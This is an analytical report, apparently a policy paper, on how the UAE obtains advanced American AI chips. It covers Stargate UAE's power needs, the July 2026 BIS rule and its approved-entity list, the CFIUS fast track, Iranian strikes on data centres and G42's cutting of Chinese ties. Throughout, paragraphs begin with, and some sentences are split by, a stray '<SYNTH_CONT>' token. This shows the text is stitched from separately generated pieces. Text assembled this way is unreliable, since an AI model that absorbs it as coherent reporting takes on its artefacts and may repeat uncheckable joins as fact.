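No data centre runs at full load all year, so these are upper limits. But at 70% of full load, Stargate UAE's 1 GW would need 7.2 TWh a year, while the consultancy Wood Mackenzie expects all Emirati data centres to use just over 6 TWh in 2030. That forecast mainly covers the ordinary data centres that banks and phone companies rent, so the AI campus would add to it. Solar power can't meet demand on August nights, when the whole country is running its air conditioning. Much of the cheap energy that the UAE offers its partners therefore depends on gas and nuclear capacity that it would have to build or take from other users.

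### How many chips 200 megawatts can run

Stargate UAE's first phase is meant for Nvidia's GB300 chips. Each chip draws up to 1.4 kilowatts by itself, but SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA GB300 NVL72* puts the total at 2.12 kilowatts per chip, including ordinary processors, network equipment and cooling. At that rate, the first phase's 200,000 kilowatts could run about 94,000 chips.

The manufacturer's figures for a whole rack give a similar estimate. Lenovo, which sells these racks, rates each at 135 kilowatts in normal use and up to 155 at peak. At 135 kilowatts, 200 megawatts can run 1,481 racks, or about 107,000 chips. The rack's rating excludes the building's cooling plant, so this estimate assumes, as Epoch AI does, that all 200 megawatts are for computing. Both estimates are close to the 100,000 chips IT Business Net reports for the first phase. One gigawatt can run five times as many, or about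 half a million.

Nvidia has since brought out a successor, Vera Rubin, which uses more power per chip. Philpot's *NVIDIA Unveils the Vera Rubin NVL72* lists the power draw of a 72-chip rack as 190 to 230 kilowatts, depending on the setting.

| Equipment | Power per 72 chips | Chips on 200 MW | Chips on 1 GW |
|---|---|---|---|
| GB300, normal use | 135 kW | 107,000 | 533,000 |
| GB300, with a share of cooling | 153 kW | 94,000 | 472,000 |
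| GB300, peak | 155 kW | 93,000 | 465,000 |
| Vera Rubin, lower setting | 190 kW | 76,000 | 379,000 |
| Vera Rubin, higher setting | 230 kW | 63,000 | 313,000 |

The cluster can have fewer chips without losing computing power if each chip is faster. Nvidia claims that Vera Rubin is up to five times as fast as its predecessor at running AI models. Epoch AI expects the cluster's computing power to grow eightfold as its electricity supply grows fivefold, from the first 200 megawatts to the full gigawatt, because the later buildings would get better chips.

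The UAE needs far more chips than any single American approval covers. G42's November 2025 authorisation covered up to 35,000 GB300s, about a third of what the first phase needs. Five gigawatts would take roughly 2.5 million GB300s.

### Faster approval for investments in the United States

The faster path that Al Hajeri promised Emirati investors at the signing was a fast track through CFIUS. This would be valuable to a country with so much money in American technology. But the fast track did not exist in January 2026 and still does not, and getting into it does not require Pax Silica membership.

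CFIUS is a committee of US government departments chaired by the Treasury. A foreign investor and the American company it wants to invest in file either a short declaration, which the committee assesses within 30 days, or a full notice, which starts a review of up to 45 days. If the committee has concerns after the review, it can investigate for another 45 days, after which the president has 15 days to decide whether to block the deal. The committee can also clear a deal with conditions, such as barring the investor from access to certain technology.

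Most filings are voluntary, but investors file anyway because the government can force them to undo a deal that CFIUS never cleared. Filing is compulsory in two main situations. The first is when a government-owned investor takes a large stake in a business that deals in sensitive technology, infrastructure or personal data. The second is when the business makes "critical technology" that it would need US permission to export to the investor, even if no export is planned.

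The July 2026 rule created a narrow exemption from the second requirement. Morgan Lewis explains that an investor can avoid the compulsory filing if it is eligible for one of three standing exceptions to export licensing. The new rule lets Emirati government agencies use one of these, Strategic Trade Authorization (STA). G42 and Core42 cannot use it, because BIS approved them only to receive advanced chips. Morgan Lewis concludes that the exemption seems limited to the UAE government.

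Hardly any Emirati investment is likely to benefit from this gap. Abu Dhabi's funds and companies, rather than ministries, usually buy the stakes in American technology companies. According to Morgan Lewis, the approval for government agencies does not extend to state-owned corporations, so it seems to leave out Mubadala. If a ministry did buy a large stake in a sensitive business, it would probably have to file anyway because it belongs to a foreign government. CFIUS can also examine deals that nobody had to report. BIS could later add Emirati companies to the STA list, which would be a real improvement for them.

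The fast track is called the Known Investor Program. Gibson Dunn (2026), another law firm, traces it to President Trump's America First Investment Policy, which called for an expedited process for investors from "specified allied and partner sources". An investor answers a long questionnaire before it has a deal to propose, so that the committee already knows its owners, managers and foreign ties when a filing arrives. CFIUS has been testing the program since May 2025 with some of its most frequent filers. They take part confidentially, so an Abu Dhabi fund may be among them.

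The Treasury asked for public comments on the programme in February 2026, and Sidley's *U.S. Treasury Publishes Its Proposal for a “Fast Track” CFIUS Known Investor* (2026) called the proposed conditions stringent. According to Hughes Hubbard's *CFIUS Seeks Public Input on Proposed Known Investor Program*, an investor would need a record of dealing with CFIUS and complying with its decisions. It would also have to show that its ownership, management, staff and supply chain have only limited ties to adversary countries. In September, a US official said he expected to introduce the programme in 2027 (Fitzgerald, *US expects to introduce fast-track foreign investment next year, official says*, 2026).

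Al Hajeri therefore spoke too early, at best. On a charitable reading, joining Pax Silica helps the UAE count as a "partner source", and the big Abu Dhabi funds probably have the filing history. But the conditions apply to each investor separately, and the one about adversary countries penalizes hedging between the US and China. A fund that keeps substantial Chinese partners or suppliers could face a slower review, regardless of what its government has signed.

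### The June summit and the joint projects

Al Hajeri also promised "seats on the table", and the UAE got them. At the June 2026 summit, its delegation met the United States and eleven other members, including India, Israel, Norway and Costa Rica, "to explore prospects of cooperation", according to the UAE's foreign ministry. The UAE also signed the joint statement on AI opportunity. Combs (2026) reported in *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* that the American hosts announced new initiatives to expand Pax Silica. Almheiri wrote afterwards that much of the real work at such gatherings happens on the sidelines, which may well be true but is impossible to check.

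Al Hajeri called Pax Silica a "practical framework" and said the UAE would support it through investments and shared projects, but the ministry did not announce a contract or a sum of money from the summit. In January he had said that an AI investment deal with South Korea, another member, was coming "very soon". The large sums between the UAE and the United States come from elsewhere and are at very different stages.

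| Item | Amount | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| Stargate UAE | about $30 billion | first 200 megawatts under construction |
| MGX's AI fund | $49 billion | raised, for investment across AI |
| US award to GlobalFoundries for a quantum chip foundry | $375 million | awarded by the US Commerce Department |
| New OpenAI funding round | $20–30 billion in total | Gulf funds reportedly discussing a share |
| Emirati investment plan for the United States | $1.4 trillion | a political target |

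Stargate UAE is the most solid of these, and the two governments announced it seven months before Pax Silica existed. The $375 million is American public money for a company that Mubadala backs, so it benefits the UAE, though the foundry will be in the United States. *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment* (Lee, 2026) reports the possible OpenAI investment, as well as a series of agreements that the company signed in Abu Dhabi with government bodies, state investors and energy companies.

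The $1.4 trillion figure needs the most caution. The UAE announced it in March 2025 as a ten-year plan, which averages $140 billion a year, about a quarter of the country's annual output. In October 2026 the ambassador, Yousef Al Otaiba, said the plan was ahead of its first-year targets, but EconoTimes' *UAE Says $1.4 Trillion U.S. Investment Plan Is Ahead of First-Year Targets* (2026) notes that he disclosed neither the targets nor an itemised total. Without those figures, nobody can tell how much of the investment is new and how much would have happened anyway.

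Apart from chips, joining Pax Silica itself has mostly given the UAE access to officials from other member countries. This has some value, because officials who meet regularly can sort out a delayed shipment or a suspicious customer by telephone, and a small country rarely gets to help draft texts with the United States and Japan. But none of the money in the table depended on the UAE joining.

### Dependence on Nvidia

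The UAE has built its AI plans around Nvidia's chips, and in November 2026 Nvidia was in turmoil. According to Hancock (2026), in *Gulf’s $AI Ambitions at Risk as Nvidia Turmoil Threatens UAE*, Jensen Huang left as head of the company amid a personal scandal that involved a suspected Chinese spy. Huang had dealt with Gulf leaders personally and was the public face of Nvidia's sales to governments that wanted their own AI computing.

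The experts Hancock cited did not expect existing orders to suffer. Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute told her that the deals with G42 and with Humain, its Saudi counterpart, rest on agreements between governments, though losing Huang "takes something off the table". Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment assumed that Nvidia would honour its contracts, pay more attention to compliance and announce fewer big new deals.

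The greater danger for the UAE is in Washington. The scandal gave members of Congress a new argument for tighter chip controls. Chuck Schumer, who leads the Democrats in the Senate, urged Congress to pass several bills to tighten them, and John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House committee on China, wanted such controls in the annual defence bill. The UAE had nothing to do with the affair, but it is exposed to American scandals because its access depends on American goodwill.

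Buying from Nvidia's main rival, AMD, would make the UAE less dependent on Nvidia but not on Washington, because AMD is also American and its chips come under the same export controls. Google's and Amazon's own processors are covered by those controls too. The only large supplier outside Washington's control is Huawei.

### War damage to data centres

The war with Iran exposed a physical risk to data centres in the UAE. The war began in February 2026 with American and Israeli air strikes on Iran, which retaliated by firing missiles and drones at Gulf countries that host American forces, including the UAE. In March, Iran's attacks damaged two Amazon Web Services data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain. The Straits Times reported in September that Amazon's cloud services in the region were still not back to normal.

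The attacks are not known to have hit Stargate UAE. But in April Iran's armed forces named it as a potential target in a video that included a map and the caption "Nothing stays hidden from our sight." Two people familiar with the project confirmed to Reuters that the site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and which Iran had attacked during the war. The exact location had not been public before.

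Iran would have attacked the UAE because of the American bases there even if G42 had never bought an Nvidia chip. But the AI partnership added a very large and expensive American-branded target, close to one that Iran already wanted to hit.

Emirati officials began to review their plans soon after the first attacks. Six people familiar with the matter told Reuters that the UAE was revising the five-gigawatt project, and four of them said it would now probably become a network of data centres across the country. The first phase is likely to go ahead on the original site with added protection. Officials were considering underground buildings for the rest, and sites inside mountains for the most sensitive data, such as the military's. The UAE is mostly flat desert, so the mountain sites would have to be in the north and north-east, a long way from Abu Dhabi. The redesign also includes drone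 and missile interceptors and jamming equipment, and probably blast-resistant concrete and backup power.

G42 told Reuters that work was "progressing as planned", but added that the specifics were under continuous review for security and resilience. Reuters could not establish how close the new plan was to completion or how it would affect costs and timing. The plan will almost certainly make the project more expensive, because several smaller sites each need their own grid connection and guards. They also lose some of the advantage of training a model on one large cluster.

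All this weakens one of the UAE's main selling points, its safety. Daniel Benaim, a former State Department official for the region, called the war an "economic earthquake" for Gulf states that had long marketed themselves as safe havens. An American cloud company comparing Abu Dhabi with Texas or Norway now has to include the price of air defence, and it can't assume the danger has passed. On 17 November 2026, the UAE Ministry of Foreign Affairs condemned a renewed Iranian attack on Bahrain. Two days earlier, the UAE had signed the San Francisco Declaration, which includes a promise to protect critical infrastructure.

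## How the UAE gets advanced American chips

The UAE government and ten companies can bring advanced American chips into the country without an export licence. Everyone else there still needs one. Two of the ten, G42 and Core42, will lose the privilege on 6 April 2027 unless BIS extends it. BIS introduced this arrangement in July 2026, after almost three years of deciding on each sale separately, and did not mention Pax Silica in its explanation.

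### Licences for the Gulf from 2023

BIS began restricting sales of powerful AI chips to China in October 2022. A year later it extended the licence requirement to dozens of other countries, including the UAE, because it feared that Chinese buyers would get the chips through them. BIS used its existing country groups to decide where the requirement applied. It covered the UAE because the country was already in group D:4, which lists countries that concern BIS over missile technology.

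Microsoft found a way to bring advanced American chips to the UAE in 2024. According to Visit in Rajasthan's *Trump Administration Considers Large Chip Sale to Emirati A.I. Firm G42*, a repost of a New York Times report, the Biden administration agreed to the sale after months of negotiating security protections and a partnership between Microsoft and G42. Microsoft managed and controlled the chips, while G42 could sell Microsoft services that ran on them. G42 soon sought more than this arrangement gave it.

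In January 2025, a week before it left office, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which required a licence to export the most powerful chips worldwide. It sorted countries into three tiers and put the UAE in the middle one, with a cap on the number of chips it could receive. On 13 May 2025, just before the president visited Abu Dhabi, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule. But the chips were still held up because the older licence requirement for the Gulf remained in force, according to Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026).

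### The May 2025 framework and its chip numbers

During that visit the two governments agreed on the May 2025 framework. Sheikh Tahnoon had helped prepare for the agreement in Washington in March, when the UAE pledged to spend $1.4 trillion in the United States. The pledge helped the UAE's case for more chips, according to a Bloomberg report carried by Fortune (2025). After meeting the sheikh, David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, argued that American companies were "no longer the only game in town" and that the United States had to sign up partners before China did.

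The chip numbers come mostly from press reports. The most common figure is 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year, with a fifth going to G42. Reports differ on how long this would last. A news report republished by the crypto exchange MEXC gives 2025 to 2027, while *American National Security for Sale*, a report by the Democratic minority on the US Senate Banking Committee, describes a five-year plan.

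Five years of full deliveries would bring the UAE a million more chips than three years would. At the power ratings of Nvidia's GB300, a year's delivery of half a million chips needs about one gigawatt. Three years of deliveries would therefore supply roughly three gigawatts of data centres, and five years would fill the whole campus planned for Abu Dhabi. G42's own share, 100,000 chips a year, would supply about 200 megawatts a year.

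Helberg came close to confirming the numbers in February 2026, when he told a congressional hearing that the quota was "obviously substantial" and that he knew of no plans to authorise chips on top of it. But the quota was only an upper limit on what Washington had said it might approve. BIS still had to license every sale, and was slow to do so.

### The first 35,000 chips for G42

In October 2025 the United States approved the first licences under the framework, for sales to the UAE worth billions of dollars, but only for American companies such as Oracle and not for G42. G42 wanted to own the chips as well as house them. Semafor's *G42 leans on security in US chip talks* reports that it responded by advertising its "gold-standard" protections against diversion, the transfer of controlled technology to a user or use that the exporting government has not allowed. Even Microsoft had to satisfy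 "very strict conditions" to get its approvals, its president, Brad Smith, said, according to Gulf News' *G42 gets US approval for advanced AI chip exports*.

G42 got approval on 19 November 2025, when the Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* authorised it and Saudi Arabia's Humain each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s. The approvals depended on "rigorous security and reporting requirements", which BIS would continue to monitor. The department didn't publish the requirements. The Middle East Institute, a Washington think tank, urged it to do so in January 2026, so that other Gulf buyers would know what they had to meet.

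Just Security describes 35,000 chips as enough for a 100-megawatt data centre, though the GB300's power ratings suggest 65 to 75 megawatts. The 35,000 chips were about a third of what G42 was supposed to get in a single year. Peng Xiao said in January that the first deliveries would bring the first 200 megawatts of Stargate UAE online. That would take more than 35,000 chips, so he must have been counting on chips from further approvals, or on chips that American companies would bring in under their own licences.

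American officials also attached conditions to the UAE's future access to chips. After a meeting on 26 March 2026, the State Department promised continued access "with demonstrable security compliance", according to Bloomberg Government's *US, UAE to ‘Deepen’ AI Export Controls Talks After Joint Meeting* (2026). The first batch arrived in May, Middle East AI News' *US to ease AI chip export rules for UAE* reported, but its size is unclear. Just Security found that G42 had received no more chips before the rules changed in July.

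A year after the framework, G42 had permission for 35,000 chips and had received an unknown share of them. Its reported allocation for 2025 and 2026 together was 200,000. Just Security attributes the delay to worries across the American government. The Commerce Department reportedly wanted to see the UAE's promised investments first, and the State Department hinted at concern about passing on sensitive technology. Members of Congress cited warnings from American intelligence agencies about China.

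### What BIS changed in July 2026

The July 2026 rule, published in the Federal Register as *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*, took effect on 10 July. It made two changes, one concerning the country and the other concerning particular buyers.

BIS first removed the UAE from groups D:3 and D:4 and added it to A:5, the group of America's closest partners in export control. This matters most for military goods and for "dual-use" goods, which have both civilian and military uses. Under the old grouping, an American company showing a drone subject to missile-technology controls at a trade fair in Dubai could not use the usual exception for temporary exports. The rule also ended several restrictions on American support for long-range drones and rockets in the UAE. Analysts told Breaking Defense (2026) that the change would help the country's own drone industry.

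The UAE is the only member of A:5 outside the multilateral export control regimes, in which governments agree on which weapons-related goods to control, according to Freifeld's 2026 Reuters article, *US makes it easier to export certain military items, AI chips*. BIS can count on the other members' governments to run controls similar to its own. For the UAE, it relies on the country's own control system and on an American export control officer stationed there.

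The move to A:5 alone would also have ended the licence requirement for chips. BIS applies that requirement to countries in the relevant D groups but exempts those also in A:5. An unknown trading company in Dubai could then have ordered Nvidia's best processors without a licence, as a bank in Germany can.

BIS prevented this by keeping the old requirement for the UAE specifically. For the less powerful controlled chips, it named the country in the regulation. For the most powerful ones, it relied on the worldwide requirement in the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule. Trump's officials renounced that rule on the eve of the Abu Dhabi visit, but the law firm Covington explains that the administration only told officials not to enforce it and never formally repealed it. The rule is now the legal basis for controlling the most powerful chips in the UAE. It will probably remain in place for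 a while, since the head of BIS told Congress in July that the administration no longer plans to write a replacement.

The second change was a list of exceptions, called Supplement No. 8. A recipient on it is an approved entity. The list has three parts:

- **Government agencies**, including the defence ministry and the armed forces. State-owned companies and government contractors don't qualify.
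- **Two Emirati companies**, G42 and Core42.
- **Eight American companies** and their subsidiaries: Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI.

A sale is exempt from licensing only if the final recipient and every end user are on the list. Although the UAE is investing in Anthropic, the company is not on the list, and neither are the smaller American firms that rent out AI computing. These companies would have to apply for a licence or use an approved company's data centre.

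These exceptions explain why accounts of the rule differ so much. Just Security describes "near-unfettered access" for the Emirati government and G42, while Morgan Lewis concludes that the rule "does not generally ease exports" of advanced chips to the UAE. Both are right, because the rule did little for the country as a whole, but the approved entities were going to buy nearly all the chips anyway.

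The BIS rule also doesn't cap the number of chips. An approved entity can order as many as Nvidia will sell it, so the yearly quota from 2025, if it still applies, is now only a political understanding. The two governments could still enforce it informally, since Nvidia and G42 both have good reasons to avoid upsetting the US government.

Other companies can ask to join the list, whether they are Emirati or local subsidiaries of American companies, according to Skadden's *BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE* (2026). The commerce secretary decides within 30 days, after consulting the secretary of state and the president's national security adviser. The Defense and Energy Departments, which normally help review export licences, have no formal role. In 2024 the Washington Institute, another think tank, proposed a "known entity" list for Gulf chip buyers, similar to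 Supplement No. 8 but with a full review by all the relevant agencies.

BIS expects the whole rule to eliminate about 50 licence applications a year, saving 25 hours of paperwork and $950. It classified the rule as "not significant" for regulatory review and did not ask for public comment, as export control law allows. BIS could therefore tighten the rule just as quickly.

### The deadline for G42 and Core42

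The approvals for the government and the American companies have no end date. Those for G42 and Core42 expire on 6 April 2027, 270 days after the rule took effect. BIS says in the introduction to the rule that if the two companies "fail to become U.S. companies" by then, they will have to apply to stay on the list.

BIS does not define "U.S. company", so G42 could register a new parent company in Delaware within days and become American on paper while Abu Dhabi kept full control. BIS could instead require majority American ownership, an American board and a U.S. headquarters. According to Just Security, Emirati officials have reportedly promised something close to this, with G42 "mostly owned by U.S. investors".

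The phrase about becoming American appears only in the rule's introduction, while the binding part ends both approvals on 6 April 2027 "absent subsequent notice by BIS". G42 would therefore still need BIS to publish a notice even if it found American owners in time, and BIS could extend the approval even if it didn't.

In September 2026 Bloomberg reported that G42's executives had held exploratory talks about selling a majority stake to American companies, according to TNW's *G42 gave up Huawei, then let Washington watch its data centres*. G42 was also considering a new entity in the United States. It had made no final decision and declined to comment on the talks. No sale or restructuring seems to have become public by early December, four months before the deadline.

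Selling control of G42 to an American buyer would be awkward for both sides. Microsoft and the American private equity firm Silver Lake already own parts of G42, but Sheikh Tahnoon chairs it and the UAE relies on it to carry out its AI plans. Abu Dhabi would give up control of its national AI company to keep it supplied with American chips. The buyer would take over a business whose largest projects depend on the Emirati state for land and power, and Iran has threatened to attack the company's best-known site.

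American ownership would get G42 better terms, but BIS would still set them. Even Microsoft, an American company, needs a place on BIS's list to bring chips into the UAE without a licence. TNW therefore goes too far when it argues that American ownership is attractive because it would turn a temporary licence into something like a property right.

If G42 missed the deadline, it could still apply to stay on the list, with an answer due in 30 days, or go back to asking for licences. But a company building a one-gigawatt cluster has to order chips and arrange loans well in advance, and lenders dislike permissions that expire during construction.

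### Six buyers under the rule

Suppose six organisations in the UAE each want a few thousand of Nvidia's latest chips. The table also covers STA, the licensing exception for other sensitive goods.

| Buyer | Licence needed for the chips? | Can it use STA? |
|---|---|---|
| A government ministry | No | Yes |
| A state-owned company | Yes | No |
| G42 | No, until 6 April 2027 | No |
| MGX | Yes, with a promise of favourable review | No |
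| Microsoft's UAE subsidiary | No | Yes |
| A Chinese-owned cloud company in Dubai | Yes, and a refusal is very likely | No |

The ministry has the simplest case, as long as it uses the chips itself. If it hires a local contractor that also runs them for other customers, the chips have an end user who isn't on the list, so the sale needs a licence.

The Emirati state's approved status does not extend to the companies it owns, such as the national oil company, perhaps because the state owns so much of the economy that including them would have opened the list to hundreds of businesses. The oil company can apply for a licence, as it could in 2025, or ask to join the list. BIS would look at its record of following the rules and its ability to keep doing so.

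G42 can order chips without a licence for now. Its entry on the list names one subsidiary, G42 Cloud Technology, and Core42 has its own entry, whereas the American companies' approvals cover all their subsidiaries. Khazna, the G42 subsidiary building Stargate UAE, isn't named. The omission probably doesn't matter if G42 owns the chips and OpenAI and Oracle operate them, since all three are listed. But if Khazna were the final recipient, the exporter would need to check with BIS first. G42 also can't receive goods under STA, so anyone selling it controlled American thermal cameras to guard the site needs a licence or another exception, though Microsoft can get the same cameras under STA.

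MGX, an investment company, is the strangest case. BIS "intends to favorably review" licence applications for chips and servers that involve it, but gave no reason and wrote nothing else about the company. MGX is not an obvious buyer of processors, though it could want them for data centres that it finances. BIS's commitment is only a statement of intent in the introduction to the rule, so MGX still has to apply each time, and a later administration could refuse it without amending anything.

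Microsoft's subsidiary gained the most certainty about its access to chips. In autumn 2025, Microsoft needed licences with strict conditions to ship chips to its data centres in the UAE. Microsoft and seven of its American competitors can now ship chips to their own data centres there without a licence, and this permission has no stated limit or expiry date.

The Chinese-owned cloud company would need a licence for two separate reasons. The first is that it is in the UAE and not on the list. The second is that BIS requires a licence for advanced chips going to any company with its headquarters, or its ultimate parent's headquarters, in China, Macau or another country in group D:5, which covers places under an American arms embargo. This second requirement would still apply if the company moved to Ireland. BIS explained its interpretation of the requirement in guidance of 31 May 2026, and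 the July rule left it intact. Alibaba's or Huawei's UAE subsidiary would therefore need a licence to buy advanced Nvidia chips even if BIS stopped requiring one for the UAE as a whole.

BIS also warned that being on the list does not override its controls on particular users and uses. An approved company would still break the law by buying chips for a Chinese company. It is harder to say whether a Chinese customer may use chips in the UAE over a network.

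### Why Washington agreed

Microsoft's arrangement, the May 2025 framework and G42's first authorisation all predate Pax Silica, so only the July 2026 rule could have resulted from the UAE signing it.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) doesn't mention Pax Silica in its documents, and Morgan Lewis doesn't list it among the reasons for the upgrade. In its press release, *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026), BIS also cited Operation Epic Fury, the American name for the war on Iran, and described the access to chips as "consistent with" the May 2025 framework. In the rule itself, it added trade, Emirati investment and the UAE's improved export controls. The administration likes to advertise Pax Silica, so BIS had a strong incentive to mention it if it had helped to earn the upgrade, though officials don't always write down their real reasons.

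The May 2025 framework best explains what the UAE got. It provided for large numbers of chips to go to the country, some to G42 and most to others, and the July list more or less carries that out. But the framework doesn't explain the timing, because in its first fourteen months it had led only to slow, conditional licences.

The Iran war better explains the timing of the upgrade. Sheikh Tahnoon went directly to the White House after the war began, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by TNW, and the UAE supported the American side while under Iranian fire. Just Security describes Emirati leaders as increasingly frustrated with the United States by early summer, with construction at risk and the promised chips held up in Washington. The upgrade looks like a reward and compensation, and BIS mentioned the war in both the rule and the press release.

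Defence ties probably explain the military half of the rule. The closest precedent is India, which became a Major Defense Partner in 2016 and was moved to A:5 by BIS in 2018, almost eight years before it joined Pax Silica. The UAE went from Major Defense Partner to A:5 in less than two years. Defence ties don't explain the UAE's access to chips, though, because BIS deliberately separated chips from the country's new status and then approved G42 by name.

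Investment remained part of the arrangement. BIS announced in July that the UAE had reaffirmed its promise to match its AI investments at home with investments in American data centres. When Helberg defended the relationship before Congress in February, he called the UAE "an incredibly important partner" and immediately brought up the $1.4 trillion, according to The National (2026). In the rule, BIS values the UAE's foreign direct investment in the United States at over $1 trillion. That figure almost certainly includes shares, bonds or pledges, because it would otherwise put the UAE ahead of Japan, normally the largest direct investor.

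American officials also had their own reasons for wanting to sell the chips. Sacks said in March 2026 that letting the UAE buy them had been a turning point in making American technology a "dominant standard" (Combs, 2026, *UAE's use of American GPUs makes US tech a 'dominant standard'*). On this view, every data centre that uses Nvidia chips is one that Huawei won't supply. The argument applies to any rich country that might otherwise buy Chinese equipment, and it would explain why Saudi Arabia received the same authorisation on the same day as the UAE.

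### The charge about World Liberty Financial

Senator Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, suspects a different motive. The Trump family and the family of Steve Witkoff, the president's envoy to the Middle East, founded the cryptocurrency company World Liberty Financial in 2024. Four days before Trump's inauguration in January 2025, a company associated with Sheikh Tahnoon agreed to buy 49% of it for $500 million. According to the Senate Banking Democrats, Trump family entities reportedly received at least $187 million up front and the Witkoffs at least $31 million. Peng Xiao and G42's general counsel then joined World Liberty's board.

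In a second deal, in May 2025, MGX used World Liberty's digital currency, USD1, to invest $2 billion in the crypto exchange Binance. World Liberty can earn interest on the money that backs the currency, and the Democrats cite a Bloomberg estimate that this might bring in $80 million a year, about $30 million of it for the Trump family.

The Democrats list ten decisions since then that benefited the UAE, including the end of the AI Diffusion Rule, the plan for 500,000 chips and G42's authorisation. They write that the decisions "raise the possibility" of a pay-to-play scheme. When the July rule came out with its sentence about MGX, Warren attacked it and called for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to testify, according to *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026), a copy of a CNBC report.

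At the February hearing, Helberg said the charge wrongly assumed that the UAE could not otherwise have obtained the technology. He said the United States wants to export AI chips. TNW adds that there has been no finding of improper conduct against anyone involved.

Helberg's reply is partly persuasive. The Biden administration had already allowed advanced chips into the UAE through Microsoft before Sheikh Tahnoon bought anything from the Trumps. Some of the ten decisions were not specific to the UAE. Ending the AI Diffusion Rule, for example, helped dozens of countries. And if the half-billion-dollar stake purchase was meant to secure chips for G42, the results were slow and limited, since G42 waited ten months for a third of one year's chips.

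But the reply covers only the general policy of exporting chips. It doesn't explain why BIS singled out MGX for favourable treatment when MGX could have applied for a place on the list like everyone else. There may be an innocent reason, such as MGX's role in financing data centres, but BIS hasn't given one. The payments create an obvious conflict of interest even if they didn't change any decision. Outsiders can't tell whether they did without seeing how the officials involved reached their decisions.

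The Democrats' tenth item is a system for showing that exported chips stay under proper control, which G42 announced on 23 February 2026 as part of its involvement in Pax Silica. The Democrats count this as another favour to the UAE because it lets a company with a history of Chinese partnerships help define the standards it will have to meet. It may also be the one way Pax Silica helped with the July rule. G42 could use the initiative to demonstrate its controls to the State Department, and the secretary of state now has a say in who joins the list. A minor influence is plausible, but there is no direct evidence that it affected the decision.

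### Qatar, Israel and Saudi Arabia

Qatar's case suggests that joining Pax Silica does not in itself bring access to chips. Qatar is the best comparison with the UAE because it is also a rich Gulf monarchy that hosts American forces, was in the same missile-technology group, and signed two days earlier. Reuters (2026) had reported both countries' plans to join in a single story. But Qatar does not seem to have received an upgrade similar to the UAE's, and buyers there still need licences for advanced chips.

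Israel, which signed Pax Silica at its launch in December 2025, is in A:6, a group with fewer privileges than A:5. Freifeld correctly wrote that Israel was not in A:5 when the UAE joined that group, while Breaking Defense wrote that it was. A:6 countries are also exempt from the chip licence requirement that BIS enforces by destination, so most Israeli companies can buy advanced chips freely, as they could before Pax Silica existed. An ordinary Israeli company therefore already has easier access to these chips than an ordinary Emirati one. Just Security expects Israel to ask for the UAE's new status, which would help it with military and dual-use goods.

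Saudi Arabia has not signed Pax Silica, but its company Humain received the same authorisation as G42 in November 2025. At least some of Humain's chips arrived in December, about five months before G42's first batch. Saudi Arabia did not get the July upgrade, which is the only part of this comparison that fits the idea that signing helps a country get chips. But Qatar signed and did not get the upgrade either.

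The UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership* presents the A:5 upgrade as recognition of the country as one of America's most trusted technology partners. It explains the upgrade by quoting BIS on defence and national security.

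## Which ties to Chinese technology remain

The UAE has taken Chinese equipment out of G42's data centres, where American chips run, but has kept Chinese technology in most other places. Both national phone operators still build their networks with Huawei, and both have announced further work with it since the country joined Pax Silica. Chinese companies sell cloud services and run driverless taxis in the UAE, and Abu Dhabi's funds own stakes in Chinese technology companies. Nearly all the ties that the UAE has cut ended before January 2026.

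### Cutting a tie, separating it or leaving it alone

An Emirati company cuts a tie to China when it stops using or owning a Chinese asset and nobody else in the UAE takes it over. Scrapped Huawei servers are the clearest example.

Separating a tie means keeping it but moving it away from American technology, into another building, network or company. If G42 transfers its shares in a Chinese start-up to a sister company, Abu Dhabi still has money in China, but the firm that buys Nvidia's chips no longer owns the shares. This is a weaker assurance than ending the tie, because it works only as long as nothing passes between the two sides, and in Abu Dhabi the same few people often control both.

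The UAE can also leave a tie alone, either because Washington has not pressed hard enough or because it has refused.

Emirati officials mostly seem to want to separate sensitive technology from China while keeping other ties. *The United Arab Emirates’ AI Ambitions*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, draws on interviews that American researchers held in the country in late 2024. One top official told them that "decoupling is the right word" for sensitive technology, but only in "that isolated part of our economy". A government strategist called a complete break with China "anathema". The strategist's remark is more informative because the UAE embassy helped to arrange some of the meetings, which gave officials reason to sound pro-American.

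### G42's break with China

G42 once had Chinese partners in much of its business. It used Huawei equipment in its data centres and worked with BGI, a Chinese genomics company, on Covid tests and genetic research. It also invested in China through 42XFund. EnterpriseAM's *G42’s China-focused fund is now run by Lunate* describes it as a $10 billion fund launched in 2022 and based in Shanghai, where a former head of strategic investments at the Chinese retailer JD.com ran the office.

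American pressure on G42 began with private negotiations in 2023, in which the company agreed with BIS to reduce its presence in China or face possible punishment, according to Bloomberg Law's *G42 Made Secret Pact to Divest From China Before Microsoft Deal* (2024). That December, G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, told the Financial Times that the company could not work with both sides.

The pressure became public in January 2024, when the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party's *Letter to Secretary Raimondo on AI Firm Ties to PRC Military* (2024) asked the Commerce Department to consider G42 for the Entity List. American companies need a licence to sell controlled goods to anyone on that list, and the department usually refuses. A listing would have threatened G42's survival because the company planned to run on Nvidia chips. The committee's chairman, Mike Gallagher, said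 G42 had connections to China's government and military industry, which G42 denied.

G42 got rid of both hardware and shares. A company representative told CSIS that G42 had scrapped Chinese hardware worth $1.7–2 billion, including Huawei's. Another admitted that much of it had already lost a lot of its value, so the cost to G42 was probably well below that. The removal itself is well attested, since Microsoft officials said their staff had watched workers remove and discard Huawei equipment.

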